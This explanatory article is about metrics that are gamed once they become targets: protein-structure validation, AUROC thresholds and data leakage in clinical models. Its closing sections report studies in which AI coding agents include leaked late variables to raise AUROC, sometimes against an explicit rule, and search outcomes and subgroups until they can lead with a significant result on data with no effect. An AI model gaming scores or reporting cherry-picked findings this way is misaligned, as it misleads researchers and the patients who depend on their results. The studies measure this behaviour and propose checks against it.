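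For years refinement programs ignored these angles, so having almost no outliers was independent evidence that a model was correct. A chain built in the wrong place has to bend into unusual angles to follow the map, and these appear as outliers in the plot. In 2011 Read and colleagues wrote that programs still rarely restrained combinations of backbone angles, which therefore remained "extremely valuable for validation tests".

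*Features and development of Coot* (Emsley, Lohkamp and colleagues, 2010) describes a popular model-building program that could already include a Ramachandran score in the target it optimises. This typically cuts outliers from about 10% of amino acids to 5%. Headd and colleagues added stronger Ramachandran restraints to another program, phenix.refine, and tested them on 19 low-resolution structures. One version pulls each outlier towards the nearest allowed region, and it often eliminated outliers. The free R usually stayed the same or improved, but it worsened slightly in several structures.

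Headd and colleagues warn that restraining the angles removes an independent check and can make a poor model worse. If an amino acid is an outlier because someone built that part of the chain wrongly, the nearest allowed region may not be the correct one. When it isn't, the program moves the amino acid to the wrong region, and the outlier disappears from the statistics while the local geometry gets worse. The researchers also saw backbone restraints pull correctly placed side chains out of the map.

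They still favour using the restraints because blurry data can distort a good model during refinement, and knowledge about real proteins helps to prevent this. They recommend the restraints mainly for models that are already well built, and insist that researchers disclose their use. A related method, which borrows angles from a similar known structure, improved geometry more than fit. Across 17 structures, it raised the average Ramachandran score from 0.64 to 0.87 (1 is best), while the average free R improved only from 0.327 to 0.315. In three of the structures, the free R got slightly worse although the Ramachandran score rose considerably.

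The Ramachandran plot can still be informative when software restrains a model to fit it. Emsley and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kleywegt and Jones in which moderate restraints removed about a third of the outliers, and restraints more than a hundred times as strong removed only a few more. Kleywegt and Jones concluded that the plot kept significant value as a check. An outlier that remains despite such restraints is a strong sign of an error, but the absence of outliers is much weaker evidence that a model is correct, particularly now that programs can often remove all of them.

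### The 2024 recommendations

After a 2020 workshop, Kleywegt and colleagues wrote recommendations for the organisations that run the PDB and the Electron Microscopy Data Bank (EMDB). They quote Goodhart's law in its popular wording and conclude that "refinement targets should not be used as validation measures and vice versa". They point to several low-resolution structures in the PDB that have good backbone and side-chain scores but are poor by other criteria.

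Checks on a model's geometry fall into two groups. Bond lengths, bond angles and collisions between atoms mainly reflect how well the software enforced its restraints. Other checks are mostly independent of the restraints, so they test whether the model correctly predicts features that the software didn't impose. Backbone angles used to belong to the second group, but when a program restrains them, the Ramachandran plot, which shows those angles, becomes a design criterion, like the residual tests in Hendry's equations.

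One recommendation is that refinement programs record which restraints they used and that the PDB display this in the summary of its validation report. Another is that the report include a newer score, CaBLAM, which judges the backbone mainly from the positions of one carbon atom per amino acid. In good structures, fewer than 1% of amino acids are CaBLAM outliers, and more than 5% indicates a problem.

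Disclosure seems a more durable remedy than relying on CaBLAM, which will stay independent only until someone writes it into a refinement program. Researchers have a reason to do that, because the summary of the validation report ranks each structure against the rest of the archive on a few scores, partly to help editors and referees who are not structural biologists. Kleywegt and colleagues stress that validation is meant to find possible errors, not to help authors reach zero outliers, but an author facing a referee may still treat zero outliers as the goal.

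They also want the summary to show how well a model fits its map, because software can rarely optimise both angles and fit unless the map is very clear. For electron microscopy, the report already measured fit as the share of atoms inside the map's surface. The depositor chooses the density at which to draw that surface, and a lower density encloses more atoms, so depositors can raise the score without changing the model.

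PDB_REDO used another replacement check, the Ramachandran Z-score, as its independent score. The Z-score compares a model's overall pattern of backbone angles with the pattern in reliable structures. In real proteins, these angles cluster in some parts of the allowed regions and are sparse in others. A program that moves outliers just inside the allowed regions can therefore produce a model with no outliers but a very unnatural pattern. An absolute Z-score below 2 is normal, 2 to 3 is unlikely but possible, and above 3 is improbable.

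### Clash scores in 2,535 re-refined models

In cryogenic electron microscopy (cryo-EM), researchers freeze many copies of a molecule, image them with electrons and combine the images into a three-dimensional map. Cryo-EM has no established equivalent of the free R for atomic models. Researchers do split the images into two halves at the start and make a map from each, and the level of detail at which the two maps agree gives the resolution. However, this tests only the map, not the atomic model later built into it.

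Liebschner, Afonine and colleagues (2021), in *CERES*, ran 2,535 deposited cryo-EM models through one automated refinement procedure, with restraints on backbone and side-chain angles. The correlation between model and map improved in a large majority of cases. The geometry scores changed as follows:

| Score | Did the procedure optimise it? | Deposited models | After re-refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
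| Side-chain outliers | Yes | Sometimes above 10% | Mostly 0–0.5% |
| Ramachandran outliers | Yes | Often 0.5–5% | Mostly 0–0.5% |
| Ramachandran Z-score (absolute) | Indirectly | Mostly above 3 | Many below 3 |
| CaBLAM outliers | Not directly | Mostly 1–5% | Mostly 1–5%, fewer above 5% |
| Clash score | Partly | Typically 5–10 | Typically 10–25 |

The scores that the procedure optimised became excellent, but CaBLAM improved only a little. If the backbones had become as accurate as the Ramachandran outliers suggest, CaBLAM should have improved more. The better Z-scores are encouraging but ambiguous, because the restraints act on the same angles that the Z-score summarises.

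The clash score counts pairs of atoms that overlap by more than 0.4 Å, per 1,000 atoms, after a program has added the missing hydrogens. A lower score is better, so by this measure re-refinement made the models worse. Liebschner and colleagues think the original scores were most likely artificially low. Refinement programs include a penalty for atoms that come too close together, and a researcher who sets its weight very high gets few clashes but an unrealistic picture of the forces between atoms. The original models may also have avoided clashes by making other aspects of their geometry worse.

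Both explanations would be examples of Goodhart's law. Liebschner and colleagues also offer a third that would not be. Their own program refined the models without hydrogens, so it may have handled close contacts badly. The comparison cannot separate these causes, so the rise is only suggestive evidence that researchers had over-optimised the score.

Entry 6eu1 shows that a model can have a respectable clash score without fitting its data. The deposited model had a clash score of 6.5, but its correlation with the map was only 0.01 because the whole model was slightly shifted. Re-refinement raised the correlation to 0.72 but worsened the clash score to 17.7, so anyone choosing by clash score alone would have picked the deposited model.

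### Entry 3k78

The checks described so far assume that the data came from an experiment. In 2006 *Nature* published three models of the same human immune protein from different laboratories, and one of them had physically unlikely features. According to Kleywegt and colleagues, these features raised suspicions that the model and a dozen others from the same group were fabricated, and a US government investigation later confirmed those suspicions. Because of this case, the PDB began in 2008 to require the amplitudes behind every crystal structure, so that anyone could compare a model with its data.

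A model of Bet v 1d, a variant of the birch pollen protein, entered the archive in 2009 under the code 3k78. It came with the 2.8 Å data mentioned earlier. Its R-factor of 0.273 and free R of 0.298 were ordinary for that resolution. Bernhard Rupp noticed, however, that PDB_REDO had reduced them to 0.126 and 0.177, which was unexpectedly low. Rupp then refined the model again and did the same for 1fm4, the nearly identical variant at 2.0 Å:

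| | 1fm4, refined again | 3k78, as deposited | 3k78, refined again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 2.0 Å | 2.8 Å | 2.8 Å |
| R-factor | 0.159 | 0.273 | 0.019 |
| Free R | 0.213 | 0.298 | 0.040 |

No real protein data at 2.8 Å should fit this well. Rupp found several other signs that someone or something had calculated the amplitudes from a model:

- Protein crystals contain a lot of disordered water, which weakens certain reflections. The 3k78 data had no trace of this effect.
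- Even in good data, the strongest reflections are rarely more than about 30 times their estimated error. The highest ratio was 36 for 1fm4 and 615 for 3k78.
- The deposited model marked some atoms as absent, including a few in the backbone, where the atoms on either side were present. They were missing from the map too, although real atoms there would have scattered X-rays whatever the model said.

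The free R could not expose the problem here. If all the amplitudes were calculated from one model, the withheld ones were too, and a refined structure that fits the rest will predict them almost perfectly. Testing against held-out data can show whether a structure generalises to more data from the same source, but it can't show that the data came from an experiment.

The deposited R values looked normal because the deposited model did not match its own data. Several side chains lay outside the map, and refinement moved them back into it. Rupp concludes that either nobody had properly refined the model against these data or someone had altered it after the data were calculated. He also rules out a simple swap of the observed and calculated columns. The PDB withdrew the entry in February 2012. *Obsolete: 3K78*, the record at its Japanese partner PDBj, states that the authors were investigating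 a possible problem.

If someone calculated the data to pass the archive's checks, this is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, in which a second party has its own aims. Rupp's analysis of the files does not establish who produced the data or why. The same test for disordered water also picked out two entries whose authors had deposited calculated amplitudes by mistake. They later replaced the amplitudes using diffraction images from a decade earlier.

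Rupp recommends that researchers deposit such images, because anyone can reprocess them from the beginning. Statistical tests are easier to defeat once they are known. Rupp admits that a forger could give calculated data a realistic error pattern and so pass the test that revealed the extreme ratio of 615.

### Models that start from a prediction

Programs such as AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predict a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. Researchers increasingly use these predictions as starting points for experimental models. Kleywegt and colleagues warn that such models may require new validation methods. The networks were trained on structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), so they may reproduce normal atomic packing and other features that validation programs check.

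This extends the problem with Ramachandran restraints to nearly every geometry score. With restraints, a researcher can list the features the program optimised, but a network may have learned the typical backbone angles, the distribution behind the Z-score and the positions behind CaBLAM without anyone choosing them as targets. Good geometry would then be weak evidence that the structure is right for this protein under these experimental conditions.

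*Avoidable errors in deposited macromolecular structures* argues that any model must satisfy both prior knowledge and the experimental evidence. A prediction already contains much of the prior knowledge, so most of the new information must come from fitting each amino acid to the map. Refinement won't necessarily correct a poor starting point. The same review describes 20 related entries for the enzyme proteinase K, which all started from one older model at 2.4 Å. In the entry it examines most closely, more than 20 side chains lay outside a very clear map at 1.0 Å, and one amino acid was of the wrong type. The researchers had apparently refined the models automatically without looking at the maps. PDB_REDO improved some of the side chains, but others were too far from their correct positions for the program to fix, and someone had to move those by hand.

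## Clinical prediction models: AUROC thresholds and leaked variables

A clinical prediction model often estimates something that has not happened yet, such as whether a patient will die in hospital, so it can use only what doctors know at the time of prediction. Researchers build these models from past patients' records, which also include what happened later. AUROC, the most popular diagnostic for such models, rises whether an added variable really predicts the outcome or was recorded after it.

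### Ranking, precision and calibration

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC in many papers) is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. Suppose a model gives six patients risks of 30%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 4% and 1%, and the patients at 30% and 10% die. Two deaths and four survivors make eight pairs. The model ranks seven of them correctly, so AUROC is 7/8, or 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

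AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, also measures ranking. Recall is the share of deaths that the model flags at a given cut-off, and precision is the share of flagged patients who die. In the example, precision is 1 when the cut-off is just low enough to flag the first patient who dies, and 2/3 when it is just low enough to flag the second. The average, 0.83, approximates AUPRC. *Development of artificial neural network models for paediatric critical illness* explains that random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of patients with the outcome. An AUPRC of 0.24 is therefore no better than chance if 24% of patients die, but twelve times the chance level if 2% do.

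AUROC and AUPRC depend only on the order of the predicted risks, so they don't measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss a model with an AUROC of 0.91 that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave AUROC and AUPRC unchanged, but even women at extremely high risk would then be advised against extensive surgery.

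Real models with similar AUROCs can also differ in calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which other researchers had tested on 2 million patients. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC than QRISK2 (0.776 versus 0.771) but overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 would select 110.

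Even a well-calibrated model is useful only if it improves decisions, which depends on the costs of mistakes. If surgeons operate extensively at a 10% risk of cancer, they accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Net benefit builds this exchange rate into a score:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / n,

where t is the risk at which doctors act and n the number of patients. At a t of 10%, each false positive costs one ninth of a true positive. A useful model has to beat both treating everyone and treating no one. AUROC contains no such costs, and the 2024 guidance concludes that no AUROC value is high enough to call a model useful.

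### Too many values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9

Researchers use AUROC to call models useful, but their labels for AUROC values are inconsistent. On one published scale, 0.7 to 0.8 is "acceptable", 0.8 to 0.9 "excellent" and anything higher "outstanding". An AUROC of 0.65 is "poor" on a second scale and "acceptable" on a third. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) collected these labels in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*. They found no scientific basis for the labels and suspected that researchers were reanalysing data to reach the next label up.

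A search of more than 19 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research, found 306,888 AUROC values in 96,986 of them. The study excluded confidence limits, sorted the remaining values into bins 0.01 wide and compared the counts with a smooth curve. There was a large excess just above 0.7, a shortfall below 0.8, a jump just above 0.8 and another excess above 0.9. These irregularities involved thousands of values but were less extreme than the bunching of p-values near 0.05, perhaps because researchers have three thresholds to aim for instead of one.

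White and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- Journals may prefer models above a threshold. But the pattern was similar in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that welcomes negative results and does not select for novelty, which suggests that authors are mainly responsible.
- The extraction program made mistakes. For example, it sometimes counted a sentence about a threshold as a result, which put extra values at exactly 0.7 or 0.8. Those values fall in the bin below the threshold, so correcting them would make the jump larger.
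- Rounding creates spikes, so they excluded the 2,106 values with one decimal place. This also removed some models with an AUROC of 0.80 that authors had written as 0.8, which could explain part of the shortfall below the thresholds but not the excess above them.

The *PLOS ONE* result could also arise if researchers never write up models that score 0.68. That would still be selection, but it would not mean that the published values came from repeated reanalysis. The histogram is also a poor guide to the amount of inflation. Raising a model's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.81 is a small change that leaves a visible bump, while a method that adds 0.08 to most models would leave none. White and colleagues list a dozen ways to raise an AUROC. Most are familiar from p-hacking, such as dropping awkward observations or trying many sets of predictors, but one is to include blood tests taken after the outcome.

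### Data leakage

Using such a blood test is data leakage, which means building a model with information that won't be available when the model is used. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage in a total of 294 papers. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals don't measure how common leakage is, because the survey included only reviews that had found errors. Kapoor and Narayanan regard the original count as a lower bound.

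They distinguish eight types of leakage:

| Problem | Types |
|---|---|
| Training and test data not kept separate | No test set; preprocessing both together; choosing features on both together; duplicates in both |
| Illegitimate features | Variables that would not be available, or that stand in for the outcome |
| Test data unlike the cases the claim is about | Test data older than the training data; related cases in both sets; an unrepresentative sample |

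Earlier sections described several of these forms of leakage. A chemist who picks descriptors using all the molecules and only then cross-validates is using the training and test sets together to choose features. Near-duplicate reflections on both sides of a free R split are a related case. Calling an unrepresentative sample "leakage" stretches the word, but Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also makes a model look better than it is.

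In research on civil wars, Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in every paper that claimed a clear advantage for complex machine-learning models over logistic regression, a much older method. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better. They propose that researchers answer 21 questions about possible leaks whenever they publish a model. The questions should catch oversights, but an author can answer wrongly, and readers need the code and data to check the answers.

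Some leaks matter much more than others. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, built models on eight data sets with and without each of five mistakes, keeping everything else the same:

| Mistake made before splitting the data | Average change in AUROC (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Replacing each category with its average outcome | +2.4 |
| Choosing features by their relation to the outcome | +1.9 |
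| Copying 20% of the test cases into the training data | +1.5 |
| Standardising the variables | 0.0 |
| Filling in missing values with medians | −0.1 |

All three harmful mistakes leak test outcomes to the model. In the first row, the categories were random and unrelated to the outcome. With two cases per category, each case's own outcome made up about half of the category's average, and logistic regression gained 5.9 points. With 50 cases per category, it gained 0.6 points.

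The last row does not show that every way of filling in missing values is safe. One of the civil war papers went wrong by filling in its training and test data together, probably with a more elaborate method than medians. Sharma also left out variables recorded after the outcome. These are illegitimate features and can do more damage than anything in the table. In *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children*, researchers deliberately kept a variable for the site of a child's pain. One of its values was "no pain", so the model predicted pain with an AUROC of exactly 1, compared with about 0.96 without it.

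A less obvious example is the diagnosis codes in hospital records, which staff finalise for billing after a patient has left or died. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, predicted hospital deaths from these codes alone and got an AUROC of about 0.97. The most informative codes included brain death and palliative care. They then reviewed 92 published models that used the same public database, MIMIC, to predict events within a single hospital stay. Of these, 37 used diagnosis codes from that stay, although the database's documentation warns against it.

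### Letting algorithms and agents choose the variables

*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automated modellers make the same mistake. The task was to predict death in hospital, and some of the available variables were recorded too late to use.

| Data | Admissions | Died | Time of prediction | Variables recorded too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic hospitals | Computer-generated | 8% | Admission | New complications, procedures, length of stay |
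| MIMIC-IV, one US hospital | 430,731 | 2.0% | 24 hours after admission | Later laboratory results, procedures, length of stay |
| 12 Chinese hospitals | 1.79 million | 0.52% | Admission | Diagnoses not present on admission, procedures, length of stay |

The simplest modeller was forward selection, using validation AUROC instead of p-values to decide which variable to add. It contains no language model and cannot intend anything, yet it selected all three leaking variables in all 10 runs on the synthetic data and also selected leaking variables in both sets of hospital records. Testing on held-out patients does not expose this kind of leak, because their records also include the length of stay, and a model that relies on it predicts their outcomes just as well. The model fails only when a doctor uses it on a patient who has just arrived, whose length of stay is not yet known.

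Four small language models running on local computers also chose leaking variables, under both of the instructions that Bao and colleagues tried. They then tested larger models as coding agents, which explored the synthetic data with Python before choosing. One instruction was simply to maximise AUROC. Another added that the model had to predict at admission and use nothing recorded later. These are the shares of runs that leaked:

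| Agent | Date (2026) | No timing rule | Admission-time rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | August | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | August | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Without the timing rule, the agents broke no instruction, because nobody had told them when the model would make its predictions. Bao and colleagues call this a misspecified objective and do not attribute intent to the agents. Still, a competent statistician would ask how a hospital could know a patient's length of stay in advance. Claude Fable 5.1 apparently reasoned this way. It confirmed that the late variables raised AUROC, then left them out because they would not be available at admission.

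The Claude result shows that the failure is avoidable, but it is weak evidence that Claude is better. Claude had only three runs per condition, through a chat interface with different tools, and an earlier Claude model had used leaked variables in all four of its runs on a differently presented task. The other September results are clearer, though 0 in 10 is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. DeepSeek's first September batch had too few steps to finish reliably, and 9 of 20 runs gave no usable answer. After seeing that batch, Bao and colleagues ran a second with more steps and made it their main result. They report both, and the usable answers in the first batch agree with the second.

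The newer agents obeyed a rule that the August agents often broke. But other things besides the models also changed between August and September, and Bao and colleagues no longer have full logs of the August runs. In September, one sentence about timing made the difference, at least on a simple task where the late variables were easy to recognise.

### Why AUROC hides much of the gain

In a companion study of hospital deaths, adding all the leaking variables raised AUPRC from 0.242 to 0.444. Bao and colleagues set the strength of the leaks in their synthetic data to match this increase, and AUROC on that data rose by only about 0.06. AUPRC also rose more than AUROC on the real MIMIC-IV records, by 0.38 compared with 0.07.

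In an invented example of how this happens, 200 of 10,000 patients die. A model without leaked variables ranks all 200 among the 1,000 patients at highest risk, evenly mixed with 800 survivors. A model with a leaked variable ranks them among the top 400, evenly mixed with 200 survivors.

| | Honest model | Leaking model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors ranked above the average death | 400 of 9,800 | 100 of 9,800 |
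| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Survivors flagged per death, at any cut-off | 4 | 1 |
| AUPRC | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The leak moves the average death past 300 survivors in the risk ranking. AUROC divides this by all 9,800 survivors, most of whom both models already placed at the bottom, so it rises by only 0.03. AUPRC is unaffected by the survivors at the bottom. It depends on how many false alarms come with each death near the top, and the leak removes three quarters of those false alarms. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) likewise attributes the difference to the extra weight AUPRC gives to the highest-ranked patients.

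This does not make AUPRC the better target. When Bao and colleagues used forward selection to maximise AUPRC instead, it chose the same leaking variables in all 10 runs, and just as early. The large rise in AUPRC is visible only to someone who has already fitted a model without those variables. On its own, an AUPRC of 0.444 looks like the result of a good model. Van Calster and colleagues also object that AUPRC has no clear interpretation, varies with how common the outcome is, and ignores true negatives.

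A small rise in AUROC can also matter a lot when journals and readers use thresholds. When one agent in the LeakBench experiments removed its leaking variables, its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.78, which is a drop from "excellent" to "acceptable" on the first scale that White and colleagues quote.

### Checking when each variable was recorded

Since the problem cannot be detected from the scores, Bao and colleagues check each variable directly. They label it 1 if its value was available at the time of prediction and 0 if not. A variable calculated from others gets the lowest label among its sources, so a "risk score" that includes length of stay gets 0. If the modeller doesn't declare the sources, the program labels the variable 0. The program then removes every variable labelled 0 and refits the model.

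A simpler filter that looked for suspicious column names caught the leaks in 10 of 10 runs, but in none after Bao and colleagues renamed the columns, for instance from "length of stay" to "severity index". The check on recording times still caught all of them, and it needs no language model. Agents could also repair their own work if they got an explanation. In a small test with three runs per condition, a local model removed every leak when the checking program's feedback included the principle that predictors must be available in time for the prediction, but none when the feedback was only that it had failed.

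Timing is one of six checks in LeakBench. The others are patient overlap between training and test data, calibration, separate reporting for each hospital, handling of patients with unfamiliar diagnosis codes, and net benefit. Bao and colleagues refuse to combine them into one score because that "would recreate the incentive studied in this paper". Their results support this decision. Every small local model failed the timing check, which makes a model unusable, but still passed between 67% and 83% of the checks, so an average score would have hidden the failure.

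Separate checks can still become targets. LeakBench also reports whether a model passes all six, and in the repair experiments agents were told to revise their work until the checking program found no more problems. Some checks depend partly on what the model's maker declares. For example, a well-calibrated model fails if its maker doesn't state that calibration was assessed. Bao and colleagues chose the numerical limits themselves, and they describe LeakBench as a testbed rather than a validated benchmark. No independent experts have yet validated the rules.

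The timing check also relies on correct labels. It cannot detect a false declaration about where a variable came from or an honest mistake about when hospital staff recorded it. For the Chinese hospitals, Bao and colleagues count a diagnosis as available if the record marks it as present on admission. Ramadan and colleagues warn against this shortcut. Under US rules, coders add that mark after they have assigned the diagnosis codes, and a patient can arrive with a cancer that nobody discovers for a week. If Chinese hospitals work similarly, some variables in LeakBench's "clean" models leak too.

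Ramadan and colleagues advise researchers to go by the time each value entered the hospital's computer system, and to ask clinicians what was known by then. MIMIC has no such times for diagnosis codes, so *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) leaves the codes out of its model for predicting deaths in intensive care. The paper's audit also found that the previous version of the model had used each patient's total length of stay.

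## AI coding agents asked for a statistical finding

The hospital agents had a score to maximise, but researchers often give a coding agent a vaguer task, such as finding something interesting in a data set. Kucharski tried this in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and behavioural data on 100 people. The agent compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest result, that people with more education had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). Ten unrelated variables make 45 pairs, and there is about a 58% chance that at least one pair has a p-value this low. The agent mentioned that it had searched all the pairs, so a careful reader could discount the result.

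Many social scientists now use AI coding agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative researchers in February and March 2026 and found that 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 4% in education research. The survey recruited people for a study that offered access to Claude, so it probably attracted enthusiasts. By October the overall share had doubled to 40%, according to Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). That study also gave Claude Code to 400 randomly selected researchers, who were then more likely than a control group to use AI for analysis (42% against 35%) and for robustness checks (39% against 28%). After six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

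### A trial with no effects

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested what agents report when there is no effect to find. They simulated 100 data sets from an imaginary trial of an employment-support programme. Each data set covered 2,000 people across four sites, and a random half at each site entered the programme. The data included nine outcomes, such as employment, earnings and psychological distress, after six and twelve months. The programme's true effect on every outcome was exactly zero.

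The agent had to produce "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. A codebook fixed the general method, a least-squares regression with robust standard errors, but the agent could choose the outcome, the follow-up time, the group of participants and the control variables. It also had to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. The pressure was fairly mild, and nobody asked for a significant result.

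Claude Opus 5.5 nevertheless led with a significant finding (p ≤ 0.05) in 54% of its usable reports and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol did so in 88% and its GPT-6-Luna in 98%. Testing all nine outcomes at both follow-up times would produce at least one false positive in about 60% of trials if the 18 tests were independent, and in fewer if they were correlated. Luna must therefore also have searched through subgroups or control variables.

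Each agent also saved a program that reran only its chosen analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues ran these programs on new data with no effects, and the programs rejected the null hypothesis 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%, so the regressions, standard errors and code were sound. The error rate rose because the agent used the same participants to choose a test and to run it, as in Freedman's second pass.

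### Replaying the agent

Statisticians can correct a p-value for selection if they know the selection rule, but nobody can write down an agent's rule. However, a researcher can reset an agent and run it again with no memory of the first attempt, which is impossible with a human analyst who has already seen the data. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how strongly the agent's choice depended on the result:

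1. The agent analyses the full data set, reports a p-value, u, and saves its program.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples, runs the saved program on each, and sorts them into favourable ones, where the p-value is at most u, and unfavourable ones, where it is higher.
3. The researcher gives a freshly reset agent one subsample and the original instructions. After finishing, the agent describes its analysis and compares it with the original. The two match if they have the same statistical model and the same null hypothesis.
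4. After many such replays, the researcher calculates the share of matches among favourable subsamples, a₁, and among unfavourable ones, a₀.

The selection multiplier is

λ = a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀),

and the corrected p-value is λ × u. The denominator is the overall probability that the agent picks this analysis when the null hypothesis is true, because a valid p-value is then at most u with probability u. The corrected value answers a narrower question than an ordinary p-value does. Among all the data sets on which the agent would have reported this analysis, how often would chance alone make it look this good?

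If the agent picks the analysis equally often in both groups, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. If it never picks the analysis on unfavourable subsamples, λ is 1/u and the corrected p-value is 1.

The subsamples have to look like real data, because an agent can react to anything in its files. The bootstrap draws observations with replacement, so its samples contain duplicate participants, unlike a real trial. The researchers therefore drew subsamples without replacement. In early runs, agents also spent part of their analysis on a mismatch between the sample size in the codebook and the data, so the researchers updated the codebook for each subsample.

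### A case with a known answer

To check the method, Gunsilius and colleagues replaced the agent with a simple program whose rule they knew. The program tests six independent outcomes, all with no effect. It reports the smallest of the six p-values with probability 0.8, and otherwise one at random.

A p-value picked at random is at most u with probability u. The smallest of six is at most u with probability 1 − (1 − u)⁶, the usual chance of at least one false positive in six independent tests. The true probability of a reported p-value of u or lower is therefore

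H(u) = 0.2u + 0.8(1 − (1 − u)⁶).

For a reported p-value of 0.05 this gives

0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.735) = 0.010 + 0.212 ≈ 0.22.

The multiplier is about 4.4, so a researcher who trusted the reported p-values at the 5% threshold would have a false positive rate of 22%. A reported p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.049 after correction, so a reported value has to be about 0.01 or lower to count as significant at 5%. A Bonferroni correction for six tests would turn 0.05 into 0.30, which is too harsh because the program doesn't always pick the smallest p-value.

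The replay method estimated this correction well without using the formula. With 100 replays in each group, its decisions at the 5% level matched those of the exact correction in 98% of 400 data sets, and its false positive rate was 4.2%. With 1,000 replays in each group, they matched in 99.8%, and the false positive rate was 6.0%.

### Corrected error rates and lost power

Correcting real agents is harder because they have many more analyses to choose from. Gunsilius and colleagues replayed Luna on subsamples of 200 participants from the simulated trial. They counted a result as significant only if the upper confidence limit of its corrected p-value was below 0.05. They also simulated trials in which the programme did raise employment after twelve months, with some knock-on effects on hours, earnings and training. These are the shares of data sets with a significant result:

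| True effect on employment | One planned test | Luna's reported p-value | Luna's programs on new data | Replay correction, 240 replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% by design | 98% | 4–6% | 2% |
| 6.2 percentage points | 79% | 100% | 68% | 49% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99% | 100% | 98% | 88% |

Luna's own p-value was significant in 98% of trials of a useless programme and 100% of trials of an effective one, so significance gave almost no information about whether a programme worked. The replay correction restored most of that information, and its false positive rate was 5.1% with 640 replays per data set.

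The correction also worked on data from three published economics studies, which the researchers altered so that the treatment had no effect. Luna reported a significant finding in 97% of the 102 altered data sets, and the correction reduced this to 5.9%. The rates for the individual studies were 0%, 8.8% and 8.8%, but each study had only 34 data sets, so 8.8% represents three false positives.

The correction reduces power. It detected the smaller effect 49% of the time, compared with 79% for a planned test, partly because Luna chose an outcome with no true effect in 12 of the 99 data sets. Splitting the data would probably do no better, because a planned test on half the participants would detect the smaller effect about 50% of the time, and the agent would first have to find the right outcome in the other half. But splitting the data needs only one agent run, while the correction needs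 hundreds. In some experiments, an agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as its program took to run.

The corrected p-values were also imprecise. Luna chose its original analysis again in 10.1% of favourable subsamples and only 0.31% of unfavourable ones, so most estimates relied on a few matches. In 19 of 99 data sets there were no matches, and the researchers treated the result as not significant. In the other 80, the confidence intervals had an average width of 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median correction multiplied the reported p-value by 19, which would turn 0.01 into 0.19. For an agent as selective as Luna, the method is better at showing that a p-value is unreliable than at estimating the correct one.

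### Conditions for a valid correction

The guarantee behind the correction holds for large samples and depends on several conditions:

- The researcher must write the instructions independently of the data and not revise them after seeing results. A researcher who reads the agent's report and asks for another attempt has joined the search, and nobody can reset the researcher.
- The agent must describe its analysis accurately and judge matches correctly. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "Trust your agent" and recommend that a stronger model check the matches of a weaker one.
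- The agent's selectivity must be similar on small and large samples. An effect that attracts its attention among 2,000 participants may be invisible among 200, and more replays would not fix the resulting error.
- The agent must return to the same analysis reasonably often. If the instructions are simply to find something interesting, it may choose a different analysis each time.
- The sampling units must be independent. These can be groups, such as all the respondents in one country, but the method doesn't cover time series like the quarterly data that Hoover and Perez used, or spatial data.

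Even when all five conditions hold, the correction restores only the meaning of the p-value. If an agent compares people who chose to join a programme with people who did not, the comparison can still have omitted-variable bias, whatever the multiplier is.

### Restaurants and the minimum wage

Gunsilius and colleagues then gave agents the data from a famous 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. The data covered 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and neighbouring Pennsylvania, which had not. The researchers asked each agent for the most statistically compelling finding among the analyses it could justify.

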